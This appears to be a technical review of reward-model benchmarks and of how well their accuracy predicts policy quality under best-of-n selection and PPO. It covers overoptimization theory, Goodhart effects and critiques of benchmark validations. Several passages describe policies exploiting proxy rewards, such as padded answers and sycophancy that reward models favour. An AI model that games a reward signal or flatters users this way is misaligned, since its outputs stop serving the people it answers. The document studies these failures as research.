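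Under best-of-n, accuracy on one kind of prompt mostly predicts results on the same kind. This is clearest for mathematics, where accuracy on mathematics prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on those prompts, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other four categories. Under PPO this pattern disappeared. The correlation between mathematics accuracy and mathematics outcomes was only 0.15, and accuracy on safety prompts was the best predictor in every category except code. Wen and colleagues suggest that the categories influence each other during PPO, which is plausible because best-of-n treats every prompt separately, while PPO adjusts one set of weights for all of them.

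They also had GPT-4o reword some of the test prompts, or replace them with new prompts of the same type, so that the benchmark and the downstream task no longer matched. Rewording made little difference to best-of-n, but for PPO the Spearman correlation kept falling as they reworded more of the prompts.

The results don't settle whether test answers work best when the policy itself writes them. With answers from Llama-3-8B, the policy's own model, the correlation was 0.648 for PPO, the highest of the five sources tested, but 0.644 for best-of-n, the lowest. RewardBench's original answers gave the highest correlation for best-of-n.

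The quality of the answers in the test pairs mattered more. Wen and colleagues sorted many answers to each prompt by gold reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs matched a top answer with a middling one for PPO, and a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n. They suggest that PPO optimizes harder, so the trained policy mostly writes answers near the top, and the proxy has to score those accurately. It is less clear why middling answers should matter for best-of-n, since the best of 1,280 answers should also be well above the middle.

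Scoring five answers per prompt instead of two, and counting all ten pairs among them, raised the Spearman correlation slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. The correlation also varied less than half as much from one sample of answers to the next, which may be the more useful effect. For a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt usually worked better than more prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test set grew. For a fixed number of noisy human-style comparisons, extra answers per prompt still helped predict best-of-n but made no significant difference for PPO.

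Calibration error was almost useless as a predictor (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO). It measures whether the gaps between a reward model's scores convert into the right probabilities, but a reward model can scale these gaps badly and still rank every answer correctly.

### What accuracy would imply if errors were only noise

How good should a policy be if its reward model has 75% accuracy? Wen and colleagues answer this for the simplest kind of error, where the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise:

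$$r = r^* + z, \qquad r^* \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_r^2), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The correlation between proxy and gold scores is then ρ = σ_r / √(σ_r² + σ²). More noise means a lower ρ.

Take two answers to the same prompt. The difference between their gold scores and the difference between their proxy scores are both normal with mean zero, and their correlation is also ρ. The proxy ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. Wen and colleagues write this probability as an integral and solve it numerically, but there is a standard closed form for correlated normal variables. With a for accuracy,

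$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho = \sin\!\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

Next, consider an answer with proxy score c. Part of that score is luck, and the expected gold score is only

$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r = c] = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}\, c = \rho^2 c$$

So each point of proxy reward that optimization gains brings ρ² = sin²(π(a − ½)) points of gold reward.

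The normalised drop ratio is higher because it compares two gains in gold reward. Let m be the expected maximum of n standard normal variables. Selecting with the gold model raises expected gold reward by σ_r m. Selecting with the proxy raises expected proxy reward by √(σ_r² + σ²) m, and multiplying by ρ² gives a gold gain of ρσ_r m, so the ratio of the two gold gains is ρ.

| Accuracy | Size of noise relative to gold (σ/σ_r) | Gold gain per unit of proxy gain (ρ²) | Expected NDR under best-of-n (ρ) |
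|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.1 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

A reward model with 75% accuracy has as much noise as signal, but it would still deliver 71% of the gain that a perfect one could. That share doesn't depend on n, the number of answers sampled, so sampling more would never hurt. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* likewise concludes that gold reward would always rise with proxy reward if independent noise were the only problem.

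### Where the data depart from the noise model

Wen and colleagues plotted their best-of-n results against the ρ² curve and found outliers. Some of the mismatch may come from using the wrong curve. They normalized the scores before taking the ratio of gold to proxy reward, and if that gave both sets of scores the same variance, the right curve is ρ, not ρ². At 75% accuracy, the expected value would then be 0.71 instead of 0.50.

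Two other departures from the noise model don't depend on the curve. When the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped, gold reward eventually declined for nearly every proxy as n grew, which independent noise can't produce, but it hardly fell when the gold model was trained on clean labels, as the noise model predicts. Proxies of similar accuracy appeared in both groups, so accuracy alone didn't determine whether gold reward declined.

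The other departure is that the losses depend on which reward model is gold. Two reward models agree equally often whichever is gold, so each pair has a single accuracy. If their scores were jointly normal, the drop ratio under best-of-n would also be the same in both directions, since it would equal the correlation between the scores. In the actual results, swapping the gold model and the proxy often changed the ratio, and accuracy can't predict that difference even if measured exactly.

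Correlated errors alone wouldn't explain why gold reward rises and then falls. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that when gold reward and error are jointly normal, selection still raises gold reward without limit, provided that gold reward varies more than the error. Joint normality makes the relationship linear, so an extra point of proxy reward adds the same expected gold reward among ordinary answers as among extreme ones. For gold reward to fall after rising, the relationship has to be curved. For example, a reward model that favors detail may be right about most answers, which are too brief, and wrong about the longest, which are padded. It would be accurate on ordinary pairs, but best-of-1,280 sampling would still select padded answers.

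Extreme errors could also make the noise model fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when errors are independent of true quality and extreme ones are very rare (a "light-tailed" distribution), true quality can rise without limit as the KL penalty weakens. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn enormous reward but are no better than the starting policy, because an extreme reward then usually results from an extreme error. They scored 16,000 samples from a Llama chat model with one public reward model and found a roughly normal distribution, which suggests light tails. But they think that independence fails in practice. That makes a bend in the relationship the more likely cause of the declines, although Wen and colleagues attribute them only to "more complex" effects.

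A newer experiment shows that the normal model is still a useful approximation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. Treating answers as draws from a normal distribution, they predicted that the highest gold reward would grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With noiseless labels, the prediction accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation. However, they recorded the best result over all values of n up to 8,192, which leaves out any decline after the peak. The logarithm without the square root fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2% for the smallest proxy under best-of-n).

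### Why a small average error can still be costly

Fluri, Lang and colleagues had already argued on theoretical grounds, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), that a reward model's low training error does not guarantee low regret for the resulting policy. Training error is an average over the answers in the training data, but optimization can favour answers that are rare there.

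A reward model can be accurate on almost all pairs of answers and still produce a bad policy. Suppose one in every 1,000 answers from the starting policy is worthless, and the reward model scores these answers above all others but ranks the rest perfectly. Its accuracy on random pairs is 99.8%. Best-of-16 selects a worthless answer on only 1.6% of prompts, so the mistake hardly matters, but best-of-1,280 selects one on 72% of prompts.

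Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version for best-of-n and state its conditions. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on answers from the starting policy, and R the largest possible reward. Let C, the coverage, measure how much more probable a good comparison policy makes its answers than the starting policy does. If n is large enough relative to C, the loss compared with that policy is at most a constant times

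$$R \, \frac{C \log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n \, \varepsilon^2}$$

As n grows, the left-hand term shrinks and the right-hand term, the loss from overoptimization, grows. Huang and colleagues show that some combinations of policy and reward model actually lose about √(nε²).

So low error guarantees low regret, but only if the error is low relative to the amount of optimization. Ignoring constants, keeping the right-hand term below 0.1 requires an ε² below 0.0006 for n = 16 and below 0.000008 for n = 1,280. A better selection method can remove the dependence on n, but for any method there are cases where the loss is at least ¼√(Cε²). A policy that rarely writes good answers therefore needs a more accurate reward model.

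The usual defence is the KL penalty. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. It shows that optimizing the proxy without restraint can break this correlation and leave the policy worse than it started. To prevent this, it proposes a penalty based on χ² divergence, which grows much faster than KL divergence when the policy makes a rare answer common.

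These worst-case theorems prove that bad combinations exist, not that developers often meet them. Correlations of 0.6 to 0.75 suggest that accuracy is more informative than it would be in the worst case, but those correlations come from reward models with an unusual kind of error.

### Random flips are not real biases

Flipping labels at random is a convenient way to make reward models of graded quality, but a strange one, because with enough data it wouldn't change how they rank answers. Suppose labellers prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and someone then flips 20% of the labels. A now wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. With enough data, the reward model learns a smaller gap between the scores (0.75 instead of 1.39) but still scores A higher. The same holds for every pair as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, so random flips change the order of answers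 only because training data are limited.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained four language models on each. In 14 of the 16 cases, the reward model kept at least 88% of its peak accuracy. Its predictions became less confident, moving toward 50%, but did not reverse. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on data with half of the labels random still scored 76% on RewardBench.

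Wen and colleagues' ten reward models share a base model and were trained on the same prompts and answers, so they differ mainly in confidence and in scattered mistakes. If all ten give longer answers higher scores, the gold model does too, and length counts as quality in the experiment.

Real reward models have consistent biases. For each biased prompt, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sampled 64 answers that agreed with the prompt and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art reward models are sensitive to the writing style of particular language models, so a policy that shares the favoured style can earn inflated rewards regardless of answer quality. Over thousands of training prompts, random errors tend to cancel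 out while consistent ones add up, and two reward models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how much of their error is consistent.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates labellers who make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, and Aouad and colleagues did the same in their noisy experiments. This noise resembles human error better than uniform flipping does, but it still doesn't systematically favour any particular kind of answer.

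Wen and colleagues also varied the size of the base model from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and, separately, the amount of training data. Accuracy predicted the best-of-n outcome in both cases, though much less well when only the data varied. In another test, they used existing public reward models for best-of-32 selection and had GPT-4o grade the answers on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. Reward models with higher RewardBench accuracy generally selected better answers, but answer quality varied widely among models with similar accuracy. All of these checks used best-of-n, so the PPO result comes only from reward models made by flipping labels.

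In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of reward models can matter. They used 14 existing reward models on mathematics problems, where the final answer can be marked correct or incorrect. For each model, they measured how far its scores drifted from actual correctness as best-of-n grew to 1,024 answers. This drift also correlated well with PPO results (r² above 0.7). They then tested which benchmark designs predicted the drift. RewardBench's mathematics design, which compares human solutions with wrong answers from an early version of GPT-4, had an r² of 0.03 with one of the two policies. A design with three correct and three incorrect answers from a variety of models reached 0.94.

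Kim and colleagues blame differences in style. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model's preference for shorter or longer solutions could decide its score. In the flipped-label experiment, the original RewardBench answers best predicted best-of-n results. The gold and proxy models in that experiment had learned similar length preferences, so a difference in length could hardly distinguish them.

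## Benchmarks validated by their own authors: RMB, RM-Bench and later examples

Many papers that introduce a reward model benchmark include a short study to validate it. Five such papers appeared between October 2024 and April 2026, and in each the new benchmark predicted the results better than an older one did. The newer benchmarks may be better, but their makers also chose the reward models, the outcome to predict and the benchmarks to compare against, and those choices can be enough to make a new benchmark look better.

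### Five benchmarks and how their makers tested them

For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sorted real user prompts into 49 kinds of situation and had GPT-4 grade answers from 14 language models. Besides pairs of answers, RMB contains lists in which the reward model has to score one good answer above several worse ones. To validate the benchmark, they used best-of-5 selection on three existing tests: MixEval-Hard (questions with known answers), Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) and AdvBench (harmful requests). RMB's rankings of reward models had positive Spearman correlations with the results, generally higher for the lists than for the pairs, while RewardBench's correlations were poor. They did not try PPO because they considered it slow and unstable.

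*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models notice small errors and ignore style. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both right and wrong, and each answer has a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with markdown. "Hard accuracy" is the share of comparisons a reward model gets right when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Even the reward model with the highest average score, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had a hard accuracy of 46.6%, which is worse than guessing.

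Liu and colleagues' main check of RM-Bench used four reward models and the four PPO policies that an earlier project, Tulu 2.5, had trained with them. The reward models differed only in their preference data. RM-Bench scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with the policies' results in mathematics, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Liu and colleagues describe the correlation as strong in the abstract but moderate in the body of the paper, where they report a p-value of 0.07. That p-value is consistent with 12 data points, presumably four reward models times three groups of tasks, in which case the points are not independent. In a smaller check, they used best-of-n with the policy tulu-2-13b on HumanEval (programming) and MATH, and found that reward models with higher RM-Bench scores selected better answers.

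Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, introduced CARB, which covers ten cultures, each in its own language. A reward model must pick the one answer of four that fits the culture. They ran best-of-16 with 20 reward models and trained policies with 17 using GRPO, a policy gradient algorithm whose baseline is the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. CARB accuracy accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the trained policies' results (a Pearson correlation of at least 0.77), while M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench, accounted for less than 10%. Of the five papers, this one has by far the most policies trained by reinforcement learning.

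*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that doesn't use the reward model's scores. A small classifier is trained to predict labels such as "harmful" or "correct" from the internal representation that the reward model's last layer uses to compute the score. The classifier's accuracy is the reward model's result. MRMBench therefore measures what information a reward model has about an answer, not whether it rewards the right things. If the sign of every score were reversed, the reward model would train a policy to write bad answers, but its MRMBench result would stay the same.

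To validate MRMBench, Huo and colleagues trained each of two Llama models on five amounts of data, between 50,000 and 400,000 pairs, and used the resulting ten reward models for PPO. GPT-4 then compared the trained policies' answers with the starting policy's. The Pearson correlation between these comparisons and MRMBench scores was above 0.8 for each of six qualities, including harmlessness and verbosity. People who judged 200 samples on three of those qualities gave a similar result.

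*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models can identify the answer that suits a particular user. Each of its 2,830 prompts comes with a rubric, which is a short list of what the user cares about. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that follows the rubric and one that avoids it. The reward models are given neither the rubric nor the user's history. To validate the benchmark, the paper used six public reward models with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, for both best-of-16 and PPO without a KL penalty. A larger Qwen model then graded the resulting answers against the rubrics.

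| Benchmark | Reward models | Policy | Method | Outcome | Correlation | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMB | Scoring models only; eight on its leaderboard | Several | Best-of-5 | MixEval-Hard, Arena-Hard, AdvBench | Positive (Spearman) | RewardBench: poor |
| RM-Bench | 4 | tulu-2-13b | PPO | Mathematics, code and safety tests | 0.55 (Pearson) | RewardBench: 0.21 |
| RM-Bench | Several | tulu-2-13b | Best-of-n | HumanEval, MATH | Positive | – |
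| CARB | 20 | Several | Best-of-16 | Three cultural tests | Strongly positive (Spearman) | M-RewardBench: weak |
| CARB | 17 | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | GRPO | Three cultural tests | r² above 0.6 | M-RewardBench: r² below 0.1 |
| MRMBench | 10 | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | PPO | Wins against starting policy | 0.89 (Pearson) | RM-Bench: 0.78; RewardBench: 0.34 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 6 | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Best-of-16 | Its own prompts and rubrics | 0.26 (Spearman) | 0.09 and 0.09 |
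| Personalized RewardBench | 6 | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | PPO | Its own prompts and rubrics | 0.37 (Spearman) | 0.03 and 0.14 |

Failing such a test would be strong evidence against a benchmark, because its makers could choose favourable conditions. Passing shows that the benchmark's ranking of reward models on fixed answers also holds, in at least one setup, for answers that a policy has just written. The ranking may not hold in other setups, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge for other base models and training methods.

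The most convincing result in the table may be that RewardBench is a poor predictor. Zhou et al., Liu et al. and Huo et al. each found this with a different set of reward models, as Frick et al. had with Arena votes. Each team had an interest in that result, but their agreement is still better evidence than any one team's finding about its own benchmark.

### When the outcome resembles the benchmark

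The outcome measure in *Personalized RewardBench* nearly repeats the benchmark. The policies answer the benchmark's own prompts, and the judge applies the same rubrics that determined which answers were correct. The paper presents this as a strength, arguing that a judge can't grade personalization without information about what the user wants, and it criticizes earlier studies for relying on generic judges and unrelated tests. The point about measurement is fair, but the experiment only tests whether reward models that recognize rubric-following answers from Gemini also recognize them from a small Qwen model. It provides no evidence on whether users would prefer the resulting policy.

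The judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. Those pairs are easy to judge because one answer follows the rubric and the other deliberately avoids it. The judge gave the answers that avoid the rubric an average of 0.39 out of 1, while the highest-scoring set of best-of-16 answers averaged 0.23. If the two scales are the same, the policy's answers were worse than those Gemini had made bad on purpose, and the judge's agreement with people on such weak answers is unknown.

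RM-Bench's prompts partly overlap with the tests used to validate it. Their sources include MATH, an extended version of HumanEval, and XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest and another version of HumanEval are two of the six tests in the PPO check, and the best-of-n check uses only HumanEval and MATH. However, a program can mark answers in mathematics and code, so scoring them doesn't require a judge whose preferences the reward models might share.

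The other three benchmarks avoid shared prompts by measuring the outcome on tests that other teams built, but their judges are not always independent. A GPT-4 model labelled RMB's answers, and a GPT-4 model is also the usual judge for Arena-Hard. GPT-4o helped write and translate CARB's questions, then graded two of the three outcomes. The third consists of exam questions with known answers. MRMBench does best on independence because its labels come from two older datasets, GPT-4 had no part in its main version, and human judges repeated some of the comparisons.

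### When the reward models are easy to tell apart

A benchmark looks better if the reward models differ so much that almost any measure would rank them correctly. The reverse happened to RewardBench in the Arena experiment, where all nine reward models had high RewardBench scores.

MRMBench is the clearest case. Some of its ten reward models were trained on eight times as many pairs as others, so the number of training pairs alone might have predicted the results quite well. Huo and colleagues also reran the benchmark with different random seeds on eight strong public reward models, and the rankings from different runs correlated at about 0.89. MRMBench's correlation with policy quality across the ten specially trained models was as high as this correlation between its own runs. This suggests that the ten models probably differed so much in quality that noise in the benchmark hardly affected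 their order.

CARB has a milder version of the problem. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose reward models with varied benchmark scores, which is a reasonable way to test whether a benchmark works at all. But a developer choosing among the top three reward models can't assume that the same r² applies to them.

The four reward models that RM-Bench tested with PPO cover a narrower range, averaging between 52% and 60% on the benchmark. Guessing gives 50%, and the best public models reached about 70%. The PPO result therefore comes entirely from reward models that no one would have picked from the leaderboard.

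RMB and *Personalized RewardBench* used popular public reward models, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. Each set has one model that scores well below the others. On RMB's leaderboard, seven of the eight scoring models have overall scores between 60% and 71%, and the eighth has 45%. If the validation included the eighth model, it may have raised the correlations. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the low-scoring model had the opposite effect, as the rankings below show.

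### When the rivals are weak

RMB and RM-Bench came out when RewardBench was the only established general benchmark, so comparing with it alone was reasonable. In the RM-Bench comparison, however, Liu and colleagues chose which of their own scores to use. They used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety, but for code they used normal accuracy, where both answers have the same style. They argue, plausibly, that code answers mostly share one style. Still, with three levels of accuracy and three groups of tasks, there were 27 possible combinations, and the paper gives the correlation for only one.

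Zhang and colleagues compared CARB only with M-RewardBench, which inherits RewardBench's weaknesses and has little to do with culture. Using just one rival benchmark was harder to justify by September 2025. They show that a test of cultural knowledge predicts cultural performance better than a translated general test does, but they did not compare CARB with PPE, whose human votes are also multilingual.

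*Personalized RewardBench* has the least informative comparison. It compares its benchmark with the two halves of one earlier benchmark, which contain personal preferences from Chatbot Arena and from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from many countries. Those halves test what other users wanted in other conversations, but the outcome depends on the new benchmark's own prompts and rubrics. The comparison includes no general benchmark.

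Huo and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, because they tested two competing benchmarks in their existing form. They left out PPE and RewardBench 2, although these were available and had been validated on trained policies. They found a correlation of 0.78 for RM-Bench. Since they had no reason to favour RM-Bench, this is better support for it than the RM-Bench paper's own 0.55, even allowing for the easy set of reward models. They report a p-value of 0.046, but a correlation of 0.78 across ten reward models would give about 0.008, so one of the figures is probably wrong. With so few reward models, the gap between 0.78 and MRMBench's 0.89 may well be due to chance.

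### Why NDCG gives 0.92 where Spearman gives 0.26

*Personalized RewardBench* describes its accuracy as a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. A Spearman correlation of 0.26 hardly supports that, but the paper also reports 0.92 on another measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). NDCG comes from the evaluation of search engines, where a good result matters much more at the top of the page than further down. Here it compares the benchmark's ranking with the ranking by outcome:

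$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \frac{2^{g_i} - 1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

The reward model in place i on the benchmark has g = 6 if its outcome was the best of the six, 5 if it was second best, and so on down to 1. Z is the value of the sum for a perfect ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The best-of-16 results work out as follows, with accuracy averaged over the benchmark's three subject areas:

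| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Benchmark rank | Outcome rank | 2^g − 1 | Divisor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 1 | 1 | 63 | 1.00 | 63.0 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1.58 | 1.9 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 2.00 | 7.5 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 2.32 | 3.0 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2.58 | 0.4 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 6 | 2 | 31 | 2.81 | 11.0 |

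The contributions add up to 86.8. A perfect ranking would give 94.6, so NDCG is 0.918.

Two large mistakes lower the Spearman correlation, which weights all positions equally. The benchmark ranked InternLM2-1.8B last when it was second best, and Skywork-V2-8B second when it was second worst. These mistakes barely affect NDCG, because two thirds of its maximum comes from ranking the best reward model first. Any ranking that does so scores at least 0.90, even with the other five models in reverse order, while all other rankings score at most 0.88. With six reward models, a high NDCG therefore means little more than that the top pick was correct.

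The scale also makes ordinary results look impressive. A reversed ranking scores 0.50, and a random one averages 0.70, about the same as the two rival benchmarks' 0.66 and 0.70. A ranking with the right reward model first and the rest in random order averages 0.94, higher than the benchmark's 0.92.

The paper's other two top-weighted measures also depend heavily on the top of the list. Rank-biased overlap compares the first item in each list, then the first two, and so on, with less weight at each step. The benchmark scores 0.57 on this measure, and both rivals score 0.37. The gap of 0.20 is exactly the amount the formula adds for ranking the right reward model first.

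Weighted Kendall correlation measures how often a benchmark puts pairs of reward models in the right order, with more weight on pairs near the top of a ranking. The benchmark's correlation is 0.34 for best-of-16 and 0.48 for PPO. These figures take their weights from the benchmark's own ranking, so underrating InternLM2-1.8B lowers them only a little, because the benchmark ranks it last. With weights from the outcome ranking, they would be 0.28 and 0.35.

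Top-weighted measures do suit a developer who will use only the top-ranked reward model. The benchmark did as well as possible by that standard, since the model it ranked first, InternLM2-7B, was best in both experiments and choosing it led to zero regret. But a random ranking would have put that model first one time in six.

The Spearman correlations are no more reliable, because there are so few reward models. Removing InternLM2-1.8B raises them from 0.26 to 0.70 for best-of-16 and from 0.37 to 0.90 for PPO, while removing InternLM2-7B instead lowers them to −0.30 and −0.10.

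The PPO scores also give little reason to trust the benchmark's ranking. InternLM2-7B ranked first and InternLM2-1.8B last, but the policies trained with them scored almost the same, 0.333 and 0.329. InternLM2-20B was 11 percentage points more accurate than the 1.8B model, but the policy trained with it fell from 0.136 before training to 0.077.

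## RewardBench 2: strong prediction of best-of-n, weak prediction of PPO

To validate RewardBench 2 in June 2025, Malik and colleagues ran two much larger experiments from the same starting policy, one with 113 reward models for best-of-n and one with 17 for PPO. Benchmark scores predicted best-of-n results well. Under PPO, the scores separated broken reward models from working ones, but the highest-scoring reward models produced some of the worst policies.

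RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether the answer is on topic) and ties. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had typed to chatbots, which avoids the overlap that weakened RM-Bench's validation. In the first five domains, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the differences among the right answers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each of the 102 ties prompts counts nearly five times as much as each of the 495 focus prompts.

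### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to imitate example answers. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests: GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval+ (programming), BigBench Hard (reasoning), PopQA (facts), IFEval (instruction following) and AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests). Every reward model scored the same 16 answers to each prompt. A reward model's result is the test score of the answers it ranked first.

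The average result across the seven tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. Factuality was the domain that best predicted this average, perhaps because noticing errors helps with most tasks. The mathematics domain was an especially good predictor of results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+. The focus and ties domains were weaker predictors, which is unsurprising since none of the tests measures those skills directly. IFEval and PopQA results were the hardest to predict, but they also correlated less with results on the other tests.

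This is the strongest best-of-n result of any validation study so far, though the 113 reward models amount to fewer than 113 independent data points. Malik and colleagues probably trained most of them themselves, from a handful of base models and two preference datasets.

The choice of policy also helped produce the 0.87 correlation. Malik and colleagues tried three finished assistants (the final Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct), but these answered correctly so often that the reward models had few wrong answers to reject, and results on the different tests stopped correlating. So they used the weaker model. That is a reasonable way to get a measurable signal, but a company that uses best-of-n in a product would normally sample from a finished assistant, which the 0.87 doesn't cover.

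### Seventeen PPO runs

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models, on prompts from the Tulu 3 preference data. They averaged each policy's scores over nine tests. Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 before this training. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which learned from the same preference data without a reward model, averaged 60.3.

The reward models differ in starting model and preference data. "Tulu" below means about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and "Skywork" means 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets.

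| Reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Both | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Both | 64.8 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
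| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
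| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The first nine reward models started from a Tulu model and were trained on the Tulu preference data, some with Skywork data added. Their benchmark scores range from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7, close to the DPO reference. The correlation between benchmark score and policy average in this group is −0.26, which, with nine models, is no evidence of a relationship.

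Chance could produce most of that 1.2-point spread. Two of the nine reward models share a starting model, dataset, learning rate and number of epochs, so they presumably differ only in random seed. Their policies averaged 59.5 and 60.3. The first two Llama-based reward models are a similar pair, whose policies scored 54.5 and 55.8. Differences of about a point are therefore weak evidence of which reward model is better.

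Malik and colleagues trained three more reward models on flipped labels so that they would have some known to be bad. The benchmark did predict how these models would affect the policy. The one that scored 6.1, far below the 25% expected from guessing in most domains, lowered the policy's score by 16 points. The one that scored 21.9 left the policy's score unchanged, and the one that scored 42.0 raised it slightly.

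Across all 17 reward models, the benchmark score has a Pearson correlation of 0.72 with the policy's average, but this depends almost entirely on the reward model that scored 6.1. The correlation falls to 0.21 without that model and to −0.72 without the three flipped-label models. The negative correlation shouldn't be generalized either, because five of the remaining 14 reward models have a starting model or training data that doesn't match the policy's. With fewer of those in the set, the correlation would have been closer to zero.

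The reporting method may have slightly narrowed the differences between policies. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint across a variety of settings, so a policy that peaked early and then got worse is scored at its peak. If better reward models mainly delay that decline, these results wouldn't show it.

### An earlier sign that better reward models add little

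A year earlier, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) had found much the same with four reward models in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. (Their project, Tulu 2.5, also supplied the policies for RM-Bench's PPO check.) They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, each on either UltraFeedback or a mixture of datasets about four times as large. They used each reward model to select among 16 answers and to train Tulu 2 13B with PPO. Before PPO, Tulu 2 13B averaged 56.8 over 11 tests.

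| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The policy trained with the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench had the lowest average. The two 70-billion-parameter reward models were clearly better at best-of-16, but the four PPO averages were again within 1.2 points of each other. Ivison and colleagues conclude that it is hard to turn improvements in a reward model into improvements in the policy.

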